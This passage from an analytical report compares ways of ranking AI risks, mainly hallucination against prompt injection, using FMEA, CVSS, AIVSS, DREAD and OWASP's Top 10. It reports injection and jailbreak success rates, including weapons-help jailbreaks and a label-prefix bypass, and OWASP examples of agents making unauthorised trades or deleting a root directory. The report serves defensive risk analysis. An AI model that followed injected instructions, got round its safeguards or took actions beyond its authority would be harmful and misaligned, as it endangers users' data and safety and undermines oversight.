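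In that study, Kurakin and colleagues aimed their attacks at harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, to test whether a model would keep to its user's instructions, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model that failed this test might still have refused to send out a password. The researchers also switched off the defences that surround the Gemini models in real products. The result is good evidence that the weakness remains, but it isn't an estimate of how often a deployed product would do damage.

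A score of zero has the same limitation. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If future attacks were drawn at random from the same source, the true success rate would probably be below 2.3%, just as the hallucination rate would be after 129 answers without a hallucination. That inference is sound for hallucinations because next month's users will ask much the same questions, but an attacker who knows that 129 approaches failed will look for another one.

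### Data extraction

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists theft of private data among the goals in Gray Swan's injection contests, alongside destruction of data and unintended payments. An overall injection rate therefore includes some data extraction but doesn't show how much.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that, in tests on artificial documents, injections meant to extract data succeeded in 2% of trials against Claude Sonnet 5 and 40% against GPT-4o, a much older model. Against three small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, more than 83% of attacks succeeded in most categories.

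Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded only 10.7% of the time on average, but that low figure doesn't apply to every kind of attack. Four categories, including extraction, were at 5% or below, so some other category must have succeeded far more often. It was presumably falsification, in which the attacker makes the model write something untrue and which worked on GPT-4o every time. The test could reasonably reassure a company that fears leaks, but not one that relies on accurate compliance paperwork.

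Success rates for extraction are also a poor guide to the size of a leak, since one success may expose a single address or a whole customer list. The rates don't cover the reconstruction of training data either. Alt and colleagues point out that such attacks can recover company secrets as well as personal data, so the risk is greatest for an organisation that has trained a model on its own confidential files. An organisation that has only connected a model to such files should worry first about what the model can read and where it can send that information.

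### What a model adds to misuse

A fraudster who gets a model to write a convincing email might have written one anyway. To find how much harm a model is responsible for, one has to subtract what the person could have done without it. The difference is called counterfactual uplift:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with other available means)

Suppose 1,000 people attempt a fraud using a search engine and a language model, and 7% succeed, when 5% would have succeeded with the search engine alone. The model accounts for 20 of the 70 successes, though a list of frauds involving AI could include all 70. If the model also leads another 500 people to try, and 7% of them succeed, it accounts for all 35 of those frauds because they wouldn't have happened otherwise.

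*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of uplift. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use leading models and the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial tested what the models could teach rather than how well their safeguards worked.

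The main measure was completion of all three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five people without (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial couldn't estimate the models' effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

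Other results in the trial point to a modest benefit. People with models had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The effect may have been small partly because the alternatives were good. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also often gave wrong answers about the materials for one of the tasks.

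The trial used mid-2025 models and novices who worked alone, so it can't show what a 2026 model would add or what a trained team would gain from one. Newer tests mostly measure how well safeguards hold instead. Gray Swan reports the chance that a single jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety rules, obtains help with a weapon. In November 2026 that chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons with GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon. iAfrica adds that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

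The answer a person gets from a successful jailbreak may be wrong, freely available elsewhere or useless without laboratory skill. Jailbreak success rates therefore can't replace a measurement of uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The rates matter more as models improve, because a jailbreak can do harm only if the model has something to add.

### Adaptation against volume

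One argument for giving attacks priority is that attackers adapt. The usual reply is that errors are far more common, since a company may produce millions of answers for every attack it sees. We can test this reply on the company in the earlier example.

With human review, the company's 10,000 answers a day lead to about four serious harms a year. An attacker who sends the company's assistant one injection a day, with a 1% success rate, would also succeed about four times a year. If each success does serious harm, one injection is about as dangerous as 10,000 ordinary answers.

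An attacker can choose a target that matters, hide the result from the user and make the agent carry out the action itself. These choices raise the later factors in the hallucination formula towards 100%. Frequency alone therefore can't rank the two risks, because most false answers are harmless, while most successful attacks are intended to cause harm.

But the comparison depends heavily on the number of attempts. At one attempt a month, the company should expect a successful attack about once in eight years, and hallucination is clearly the larger risk. If only one successful attack in ten does serious harm, attacks would need to come ten times a day to match the risk from hallucination. Few companies know how many attempts they face. Public records contain few injection incidents, which could mean that attacks are rare or that victims don't notice them.

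A measured attack success rate can become outdated when attackers adapt. Kurakin and colleagues recount that in 2025, adaptive attackers raised success rates against twelve defences from nearly 0% to over 90%. At one attempt a day, a rise from 1% to 90% would mean almost 330 successful attacks on the company a year instead of about four. A hallucination rate can also rise, for instance when users start asking harder questions, but no one is searching for the questions that will raise it most.

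Attackers adapt when they have something to gain, which is a strong reason to test defences repeatedly and to limit what an agent can do after an attack succeeds. It is a weaker reason to rank attacks first for every system. An assistant that only summarises public documents, with no private data and no tools, offers attackers very little, but an ordinary mistake can still mislead its users.

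## Scoring formulas and how they change the order

Hallucinations are more frequent than successful attacks, but the attacks are usually more serious, so which ranks higher depends on how a formula combines frequency with severity. The table lists six formulas that organisations use. The first three apply to any kind of failure, and security engineers designed the other three for weaknesses that people exploit.

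| Formula | Inputs | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood–severity matrix | Likelihood and severity, usually in three to five grades each | Look up the cell where they meet | A grade such as low, medium or high |
| Expected loss | Events per year and cost per event | Multiply | Money per year |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Severity, occurrence and detectability, each from 1 to 10 | Multiply | 1 to 1,000 |
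| DREAD | Damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, often from 1 to 10 | Average | 1 to 10 |
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) 3.1 | Four measures of how easy an attack is and three of its impact | Weighted formula | 0 to 10 |
| AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) 0.8 | A CVSS 4.0 score, ten traits of the agent, exploit maturity and mitigation | Raise the CVSS score, then reduce it for mitigation | 0 to 10 |

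### Matrices, expected loss and failure mode scores

In a likelihood–severity matrix, the assessor picks a row for severity and a column for likelihood, and the cell where they meet contains the grade. The matrix's designer decides in advance whether a rare catastrophe gets the same grade as a frequent nuisance, and that decision determines much of the ranking. Some organisations number the rows and columns from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers, so a severity of 5 with a likelihood of 2 scores 10, the same as a severity of 2 with a likelihood of 5.

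Expected loss is the number of events in a year multiplied by the average cost of one. It is the product of the conditions that lead from a false answer to serious harm, with each harm priced. Because the result is in money, a company can compare it with the price of a remedy. For example, a $50,000 measure that halves a yearly loss of $182,500 saves $91,250 a year, which is more than it costs. A company can't make the same comparison for a measure that halves a risk score of 384, because the score has no monetary value.

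FMEA comes from engineering, where teams use it on products such as cars and aircraft. For each way a part can fail, the team rates severity, occurrence and detectability from 1 to 10 and multiplies the ratings. Failures that are harder to detect get higher detectability ratings, and a 10 means that almost nobody would notice the failure in time. This suits hallucination well, because a fluent false answer is easy to miss.

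### One customer-service agent, two rankings

Suppose a company's agent answers questions about orders and refunds and can look up customer accounts. It sometimes tells a customer about a refund policy that doesn't exist. An attacker could also use prompt injection to make it hand over the customer database. The company's engineers rate both risks with FMEA:

| Risk | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Score |
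|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 6 | 8 | 8 | 384 |
| Prompt injection | 9 | 4 | 6 | 216 |

The finance department estimates the expected loss:

| Risk | Events per year | Cost per event | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 365 | $500 | $182,500 |
| Prompt injection | 0.02 | $20 million | $400,000 |

The engineers rank hallucination first, while the finance department ranks injection first. Both agree that errors are more frequent and that a breach is worse, but they disagree about how much weight to give frequency and severity.

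A breach costs 40,000 times as much as one error, but its severity rating is only 1.5 times as high (9 against 6). Errors are 18,250 times as frequent as breaches, but their occurrence rating is only twice as high (8 against 4). Both scales compress large ratios, and here they compress severity slightly more. In the financial estimate, breaches cost 2.2 times as much as errors overall, but errors score 1.3 times as high when the severity and occurrence ratings are multiplied.

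The detectability rating widens the gap between the engineers' scores but doesn't cause the reversal, since hallucination would still lead by 48 to 36 without it. If the 365 errors are the ones that reached a customer and cost money, the count already excludes those that somebody caught. Engineers who base the occurrence rating on that count and then add a high detectability rating therefore count poor checking twice.

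Both rankings can change when their inputs change. If the company installs software that compares every quoted policy with the real one, the engineers might lower the detectability rating for hallucination from 8 to 4, which would reduce its score to 192, below injection's. In the financial estimate, hallucination ranks first if the yearly chance of a breach is below 0.91%, or if an error costs more than about $1,096.

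The breach probability is the least certain number in the example. A company can count its errors and check what they cost, but one that has never had a breach can't tell from its own records whether the yearly chance is 0.5% or 5%. The expected loss from injection would be $100,000 at 0.5% and $1 million at 5%, so plausible estimates could rank injection either above or below errors.

Expected loss is also the same for a certain cost of $400,000 a year and a 2% annual chance of losing $20 million. A large insurer might accept either one equally. A firm with $5 million in reserves probably would not, because a single breach would bankrupt it, and it has an 18% chance of at least one over ten years. It could reasonably rank injection above hallucination even if injection had the lower expected loss.

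### How exploitability leaves out accidents

In DREAD, which began at Microsoft, an assessor rates a threat on five factors and usually averages the ratings. Two of the factors are how much damage the threat would do and how many users it would affect. The other three concern an attacker's work: how reliably an attacker can repeat the attack, how little skill and effort it takes, and how easily an attacker could discover the weakness.

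CVSS is the standard way to score software vulnerabilities. In version 3.1, which many vulnerability databases still use, the exploitability part is

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV is the attack vector, or how close the attacker has to get. AC is attack complexity, PR is the privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and UI is whether a legitimate user has to do something, such as open a file. Each takes a preset weight, which is higher when the attack is easier. If anyone can attack over the internet, with no special conditions, no account and no help from a user, the weights are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, and E reaches its maximum of 3.89.

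The impact part covers confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), each worth 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

For a weakness whose effects stay within one system, the base score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If there is no impact, the score is zero. If the easiest possible attack causes a high loss of integrity and nothing else, the impact is 3.60 and the base score is 7.5.

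The invented refund policy is hard to score with this formula because it involves no attacker with a distance, privileges or effort to rate. An assessor might still score it by assuming that the error arises over the internet, under ordinary conditions, without special privileges, and only when a customer asks something. E is then 2.84, and with a low loss of integrity, the base score is 4.3.

An agent that is wrong in one answer out of ten would get the same 4.3 as one that is wrong in one out of ten thousand, because the base score has no input for the hallucination rate. It also has no input for whether anybody notices the error or acts on it. The score leaves out the number of attempted attacks too, but it does include how easy an attack is, which affects how often attackers succeed. Most of the exploitability part is meaningless for an accident.

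### Scoring attack paths through a hospital assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi use CVSS 3.1 to score attack paths through a healthcare assistant. They draw a tree of these paths for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records, and blocking access to those records. Each path consists of preconditions, such as hijacking a clinician's account, and an execution step, such as injecting a prompt.

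They take the exploitability of each step from a published vulnerability that resembles it. Where the attacker has alternatives, the easiest one counts. Where several things must all happen, the hardest one counts. The path score is therefore the lower of the scores for preconditions and execution. Nagaraja and Bahsi then add an impact for the goal and set the resulting CVSS-style base score beside the path score:

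| Attacker's goal | Attack path | Path score (at most 3.89) | CVSS-style base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfere with medical procedures | Prompt injection; session mismanagement; orchestration errors; model tampering | 3.89 each | 7.5 each |
| Interfere with medical procedures | Interception of the web session | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Leak patient records | All three paths scored | 3.89 each | 7.5 each |
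| Block access to records | Six paths, including prompt injection | 3.89 each | 7.5 each |
| Block access to records | Flooding the model with prompts | 2.84 | 6.5 |

Nagaraja and Bahsi calculated both columns of scores. Every goal has the same impact of 3.60, so the base score is the path score plus 3.60, rounded up, and the two columns are not independent evidence. Manipulated medical advice, a leaked record and an outage therefore count as equally serious.

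Thirteen of the fifteen paths share a score of 7.5, so the method barely ranks them. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their assumptions of easy network access, one high impact per goal and no defences. They also cite earlier work by Bahar and Wazan, who found that CVSS 3.1 hardly distinguishes between individual attacks on language models. Nagaraja and Bahsi had hoped that whole paths would be easier to separate than single attacks, but the scores remained close together. The trees do show where each path is weakest.

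The scores become more useful when Nagaraja and Bahsi compare defences. For prompt injection that interferes with medical procedures, they get these results:

| Defence | Path score | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Protect against hijacking of users' machines | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Clean and separate the text that reaches the model | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Harden all the preconditions | 1.62 | 5.3 |
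| Harden all the preconditions and require human approval | 1.62 | 5.3 |

Human approval is in the highest of the study's four cost levels, but it doesn't lower the path score here. The path score is the lower of the two step scores, and the preconditions already hold it to 1.62, so making the other step equally hard has no effect. The formula therefore doesn't reflect that an attacker will succeed less often against two hard steps than against one.

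Logging and alerts don't change the score either, because they don't make an attack harder to carry out. Nagaraja and Bahsi recommend them separately, and recommend human approval for safety. Approval can also stop a hallucination, but the scores don't reflect that because the study covers only attacks and mentions hallucination only when reviewing earlier work. The first attack goal in the study is unsafe medical guidance, but the tree has no path where the assistant gives that guidance through an ordinary false answer.

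Memorised training data causes a similar difficulty. A model can leak patient records from its training data only if it has memorised them, but CVSS has no input for memorisation. Nagaraja and Bahsi therefore assume the model has memorised the records and score how easily an attacker could query it. A score of 7.5 then applies only to hospitals where that assumption is true.

### AIVSS and the surroundings of a weakness

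OWASP designed AIVSS for agents, on the premise that the same flaw does more damage in a system that can plan, remember and use tools. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026, and the security vendor Spektion still listed it as the current version in mid-2026.

An assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 score for the vulnerability. Version 4.0 separates the impact on the compromised system from the impact on systems connected to it, which matters for an agent with access to many tools. The assessor then rates ten traits at 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identities, interaction with other agents, and self-modification. The sum of these ratings goes into two equations:

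uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of traits / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the vulnerability, 0.97 if somebody has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the exploit is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP calls this minimum of 0.67 provisional, and it reflects a judgement that no defence removes all the risk.

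In one of OWASP's worked examples, which resembles hallucination, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift an online assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate results without alerting anyone. The CVSS score is only 2.1 because the attack is difficult and has low impact. The traits add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. This brings the AIVSS score to 7.1 and moves the vulnerability from low to high severity.

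If the same assistant gave the same inaccurate results on its own, a customer would be just as badly misinformed, but the assessor would have no vulnerability to score. Entering zero for the missing CVSS score doesn't help, because the second equation would still give any agent with these traits 10 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 6.3, even if it had no flaw.

| OWASP's example | CVSS 4.0 | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
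| Injected instructions infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| An attacker takes over the agent that directs the others | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| A compromised software library runs hostile code | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| An agent keeps administrator credentials | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| A criminal uses a faked identity for extortion | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| A crafted message makes connected agents fail | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| False data makes an agent shut down a city's water | 6.9 | 9.2 |
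| An insider poisons an agent's document store | 5.8 | 8.9 |
| A development flaw leaves gaps in the logs | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| Injection makes an assistant inaccurate | 2.1 | 7.1 |

The uplift barely changes the order of OWASP's ten examples, although OWASP warns that it can substantially reorder vulnerabilities. The crafted message overtakes the faked identity by 0.1, and the attack on the directing agent is no longer tied with another example. The uplift does more to narrow the range of scores. The examples range from low to critical under CVSS, but all are high or critical under AIVSS.

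Before mitigation, the AIVSS score equals 10k + (1 − k) × CVSS, where k is the sum of traits divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. Two vulnerabilities with the same k therefore keep their CVSS order. If both have the inaccurate assistant's k of 0.63, a gap of one point in CVSS shrinks to 0.37 points in AIVSS.

The example of gaps in the logs shows that an assessor can fit some accidents into CVSS. Logs can be incomplete without an attack, and the vector is based on the assumption that a standard user triggers the faulty actions. OWASP's descriptions of agent risks also include accidents much closer to hallucination. In one, a trading agent misreads a prompt and starts making unauthorised trades. In another, an agent takes "clear cache" to mean that it should delete the root directory. Both accidents are listed under tool misuse, but the scored example for that category is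 an attack.

OWASP's advice on acting on the scores is more useful for hallucination than the scores themselves. Where the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends constraining the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw. In the example, if the operator limits memory to one session and requires a person to approve every action, the sum of traits falls from 6.5 to 5.5 and the score falls from 7.1 to 6.3, which is medium. These changes would also limit the damage an accidental error could do.

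### A DREAD matrix that includes hallucination

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put accidents and attacks on one scale in *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*. They analysed 523 cases from 2021 to 2024 with the help of six language models and human experts, and attributed 255 to the model's own workings and 268 to deliberate outside action. Their nine risk categories include hallucination and prompt manipulation.

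Their method combines DREAD with a matrix. The team rates each of DREAD's five inputs from 1 to 9 and calculates

impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users

likelihood = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

The weights come from comparisons by experts. The experts judged damage 1.5 times as important as the number of affected users, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. They considered reproducibility and exploitability equally important, and each twice as important as discoverability. The two results then go into a matrix:

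| Impact | Likelihood above 7 (frequent) | Above 3, up to 7 (possible) | 1 to 3 (occasional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 7 (severe) | High | High | Medium |
| Above 3, up to 7 (medium) | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 1 to 3 (slight) | Low | Low | Low |

Jia and colleagues tested the method on a chatbot in a search engine. Researchers had asked the chatbot ten questions about each of 50 commonly prescribed drugs. Of the 500 answers, 54% agreed with the scientific consensus, and experts judged that 22% of answers could lead to serious harm or death. Jia and colleagues rated damage 9, reproducibility 7, exploitability 8, affected users 9 and discoverability 6. Their method gives an impact of 9, a likelihood of 7.2 and a grade of high. Plain DREAD would average the five ratings to give 7.8.

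To reach that result, they had to change the meaning of exploitability. They scored it 8 because any patient can trigger a wrong answer by asking an ordinary question. This is a sensible way to include accidents, but the same input now measures both how easily an attacker can cause harm on purpose and how easily a patient can come to harm by chance.

Discoverability causes a worse problem. A high rating rightly raises an attack's score, because a weakness that is easy to find is more dangerous. But it also raises a hallucination's likelihood score, even though an error that users easily spot is less dangerous. Suppose a severe error gets a 3 for reproducibility and a 3 for exploitability. If users spot it easily and discoverability is 8, its likelihood is 4.0 and its grade is high. If they almost never spot it and discoverability is 2, its likelihood is 2.8 and its grade drops to medium.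 An FMEA rating would instead rise as the error became harder to spot.

The matrix is also less detailed than it appears. Its first two columns contain the same grades, so whether a risk is frequent or merely possible doesn't affect its grade. The wrong drug advice would be graded high whether its likelihood was 3.1 or 7.2.

Jia and colleagues assign hallucination a range of risk levels, so as a whole it ranks neither above nor below attacks. They rate a serious factual error in medicine, finance or law as high risk, a wrong technical parameter as medium, and a wrong historical date as low. Prompt manipulation also ranges from high to low, depending on the damage it does.

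They do generalise that internal failures are usually frequent and cause low to moderate damage, while attacks are rare and cause high damage. Their likelihood formula can't reliably express this difference. They rate prompt manipulation very high for exploitability and reproducibility because attackers can easily copy and share prompts. Prompt manipulation can therefore fall in the "frequent" column even if hardly anyone attempts it.

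### An index that ranks models

The Risk Severity Index ranks models rather than risks. In *Safety and Security Analysis of Large Language Models*, Akiri, Simpson and colleagues (2025) sent harmful requests to nine models, from Mistral 7B (2023) to Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025). The requests covered 24 categories, 17 on safety and seven on security. The index combines each model's refusal rate and defect rate on these requests.

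The index's seven broad topics include violent crime, illegal sexual content and dangerous code, but not hallucination. The closest examples are forged news articles and court documents, but these are misuse because the models wrote them on request. A model could therefore still do well on the index if it refused every harmful request but invented half its answers to ordinary questions.

The index gives an organisation choosing a model some information about how well safeguards hold against misuse. Akiri and colleagues found that some models answered a request they would otherwise have blocked when the prompt began with a label such as "Educational", and that prompts that worked against DeepSeek V3 often worked against other models. But the nine models are old, and the index doesn't show whether misuse is a bigger problem than hallucination for the chosen model.

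### Objections to the arithmetic, and the reply

Ratings from 1 to 10 are ordinal, so they rank problems without measuring how far apart they are. A problem rated 8 for occurrence is more frequent than one rated 4, but not necessarily twice as frequent, although multiplying the ratings treats it as if it were.

The ranking in the customer-service example depends on how the engineers number the severity scale, so it isn't a fact about the risks themselves. The engineers could renumber the scale as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12, 20 and 30, which would keep every failure in the same place and add no information about either risk. The breach's severity would rise from 9 to 20, making its score 20 × 4 × 6 = 480. Hallucination would stay at 384, so injection would rank first.

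Multiplying the ratings can also give very different failures the same score. A failure with severity 10, occurrence 2 and detectability 2 scores 40, and so does one with severity 2, occurrence 4 and detectability 5. The first may kill someone and the second may be a nuisance, but a list sorted by score ranks them equally.

A matrix avoids multiplication if the assessor only looks up the grade, but it can rank a smaller expected loss above a larger one. Suppose the company counts a yearly probability below 10% as low and above 50% as high, and a loss below $100,000 as low and above $1 million as high. The breach has a low likelihood and a high severity, so the matrix grades it medium. Errors are certain to happen and cost $182,500 a year, so they have a high likelihood and a medium severity, and the matrix grades them high. Hallucination therefore ranks first, although its expected loss is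 less than half that of the breach. If the assessor enters the $500 cost of one error instead of the yearly total, the severity of hallucination falls to low, its grade drops to medium and the two risks tie.

Cox (2008), in *What's wrong with risk matrices?*, argues that matrices can lead to worse decisions than random choice when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Jia and colleagues describe internal failures as frequent and mild, and attacks as rare and severe. They cite Cox's article when they recommend a matrix, although its argument counts against using one for this comparison.

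Defenders of matrices and ratings reply that calculating expected losses is often worse. Few companies know their yearly chance of a breach, and an expected loss of $400,000 looks exact even when one of its inputs is a guess. With rating scales, a team can discuss every risk in the same terms, and a coarse grade is enough to separate trivial risks from those that need study. On this view, nobody should treat small differences between scores as meaningful. Nagaraja and Bahsi likewise say that paths with identical scores may differ in practice, and they give more weight to how a defence changes a score.

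OWASP gives similar advice about AIVSS. It calls the scores ordinal, tells users not to average them, and recommends treating 9.4 and 9.7 as equal because both are critical. But it calculates each score by adding and multiplying ordinal numbers. It also tells users to act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 because a boundary separates them, though that gap is only 0.1 wider than the gap between 9.4 and 9.7.

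Better scales can answer part of the objection. The American and German car industries' joint 2019 FMEA handbook replaced the product of the ratings with a table of priorities that gives severity the most weight. Another solution is a logarithmic scale, on which each step means ten times as many events or ten times the cost. Adding the frequency and cost ratings is then equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent.

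| Risk | Frequency, as a power of 10 | Cost, as a power of 10 | Sum | Sum after rounding each rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 2.56 | 2.70 | 5.26 | 6 |
| Prompt injection | −1.70 | 7.30 | 5.60 | 5 |

Injection ranks first when the ratings keep their decimals, as it does in the financial estimate, but rounding them to whole numbers puts hallucination first. Rounding can shift a rating by up to half a step, and the two losses differ by only about a third of a step. The defenders are therefore right that a well-designed rating scale can separate risks that differ a hundredfold, but it can't separate risks that differ by a factor of two. An expected loss can't either if it is based on a breach probability that might be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%.

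## Practitioner votes against incident records in the OWASP Top 10

OWASP ranked the risks in its earlier Top 10 lists for LLM applications by a vote of security practitioners. The 2026 edition combines the vote with a count of recorded incidents. Practitioners put prompt injection first and wrong output near the bottom, but the incident count nearly reverses that order.

### From overreliance to misinformation

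OWASP released the first list in 2023, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The table takes the order of the first list and the 2025 list from a comparison by Manjesh S. in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025*. SC Media gives the order of the 2026 list.

| Rank | First list | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| 2 | Insecure output handling | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
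| 3 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| 4 | Model denial of service | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| 5 | Supply chain | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| 6 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| 7 | Insecure plugin design | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
| 8 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
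| 9 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| 10 | Model theft | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

Excessive agency means that a system has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task requires. Supply chain covers third-party models, data and components. Unbounded consumption means using so much computing that it exhausts a budget or blocks other users. Hidden context exposure means leaking instructions and other text that the model reads but the user isn't meant to see. Vector and embedding weaknesses are flaws in the search technology that finds documents for the model. Improper output handling means passing a model's output to other software without checking it.

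OWASP reuses its codes for different risks, so a citation needs the year. LLM07 was system prompt leakage in the 2025 list and is misinformation in the 2026 list. Eric (2026) found in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that OWASP's main page for the project still presented the 2025 list as the latest on 12 August, more than a week after the new list appeared elsewhere on the site.

Hallucination falls mainly under one entry, which ranked ninth in two successive lists and seventh in the 2026 list, but its meaning has changed. The entry was originally overreliance, which concerned people and systems that trust a model too much and whether they notice an error before acting on it. When OWASP replaced overreliance with misinformation, the focus moved to the false output itself, according to Manjesh S. The 2026 entry covers both. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM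 Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives its definition as incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading information that seems credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. The two ninth places therefore don't show that practitioners' opinion of the same risk stayed unchanged.

OWASP's definition of prompt injection also covers more than attacks. It includes input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer didn't intend, so an accidental instruction on an innocent web page would count. Since 2026 it has included instructions hidden in images and audio.

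Misuse has no entry of its own in the list, which is for developers who want to know how their applications can fail. A chatbot that writes a good email for a fraudster hasn't failed as software, so the omission of fraud doesn't show that fraud is a small problem.

### How OWASP combined the vote and the incidents

OWASP began with a vote, as it had for earlier editions. Hundreds of practitioners judged which risks matter most. The project then collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, according to ReversingLabs. It built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category. Of the records, 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The vote counts for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident records for one quarter.

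The project's leaders deliberately gave incidents a low weight. They wrote that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn practitioners' judgement, as Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports. They wanted the incident data to move an entry where it differed widely from what practitioners believed, but not to reshape the whole list. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that it had enough data to use.

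Sorting records with a program can distort a count because the 1,075 records that lacked enough detail to sort, 14% of the collection, may differ from the rest. As a hypothetical example, if injection accounted for 1% of the sorted records (66) but 20% of the unsorted ones (215), because victims of an attack publish little about it, the true count would be 281 instead of 66.

Classifiers also make mistakes, and these matter most for rare categories. If a category has 50 true cases, and a classifier finds 80% of them but wrongly adds 1% of the other 6,589 records, the category ends up with 40 true cases and 66 false ones. False additions inflate a rare category, so they can't explain why injection has so few incidents, but missed cases could. Two people labelling a few hundred records by hand would show how often each kind of error happens.

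### Two disagreements, and the weight that decides between them

Infosecurity Magazine, citing the OWASP document, reports that prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten if OWASP had ranked by incidents alone. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes the opposite gap for misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom even though it was near the top by incidents.

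How much the weighting matters is easiest to see with numbers. These ranks are invented, but they fit the reported descriptions: injection is 1st in the vote and 11th by incidents, and misinformation is 9th in the vote and 2nd by incidents. If w is the weight of the vote, the weighted ranks are

injection = 1 × w + 11 × (1 − w) = 11 − 10w

misinformation = 9 × w + 2 × (1 − w) = 2 + 7w

A lower result means a higher place on the list.

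| Weight of the vote | Injection | Misinformation | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 9 | Injection |
| 75% | 3.5 | 7.25 | Injection |
| 53% | 5.7 | 5.7 | About equal |
| 50% | 6 | 5.5 | Misinformation |
| 0% | 11 | 2 | Misinformation |

The two risks tie when 9 = 17w, or at a weight of about 53%. A committee that weighted votes and incidents equally would therefore put misinformation ahead of injection on the same data. At OWASP's weight of 75%, the order is fairly safe, because injection would have to rank below 26th by incidents before misinformation overtook it.

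OWASP probably didn't average ranks like this. Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents fully agree on sensitive information disclosure. If disclosure ranked second in both, its weighted rank would be 2, which would put it ahead of injection at 3.5 and in first place. Weighting scores instead of ranks could produce the published order. Suppose injection got 100 points from voters and 5 from incidents, while disclosure got 60 from each. Injection's weighted score would be 76, and disclosure's would be 60. Scores reflect how large a lead a category has in the vote, so one that nearly every voter fears can stay first with hardly any incidents.

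The effect of the incidents on Misinformation's rank is the difference between its place in the 2026 list and its place in the 2026 vote alone. Its climb of two places is measured from the 2025 list, so it may also reflect voters changing their minds since then.

The security vendor Mend.io, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, says practitioners ranked misinformation so low because they are used to risks with an attacker behind them. That is plausible, since security teams hear about stolen databases, while complaints about a wrong refund policy go to customer service. Invicti thinks instead that teams still judge wrong answers by how people used models in the past, when a false statement went no further than a chat window. If practitioners are out of date, their ranking should move closer to the incident record in a later edition. If their jobs shape what they see, the ranking will stay where it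 is until OWASP also asks people who handle complaints, contracts or patient records.

Voters may also have commercial interests. Constantin (2026) points out that Wilson, who co-led the 2026 list, is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam, and advises readers to keep both roles in mind. The vote may still be right, but hundreds of votes from one profession are weaker evidence than hundreds of independent judgments, particularly when most voters will have seen two earlier lists with injection at the top.

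### Does defence explain the low injection count?

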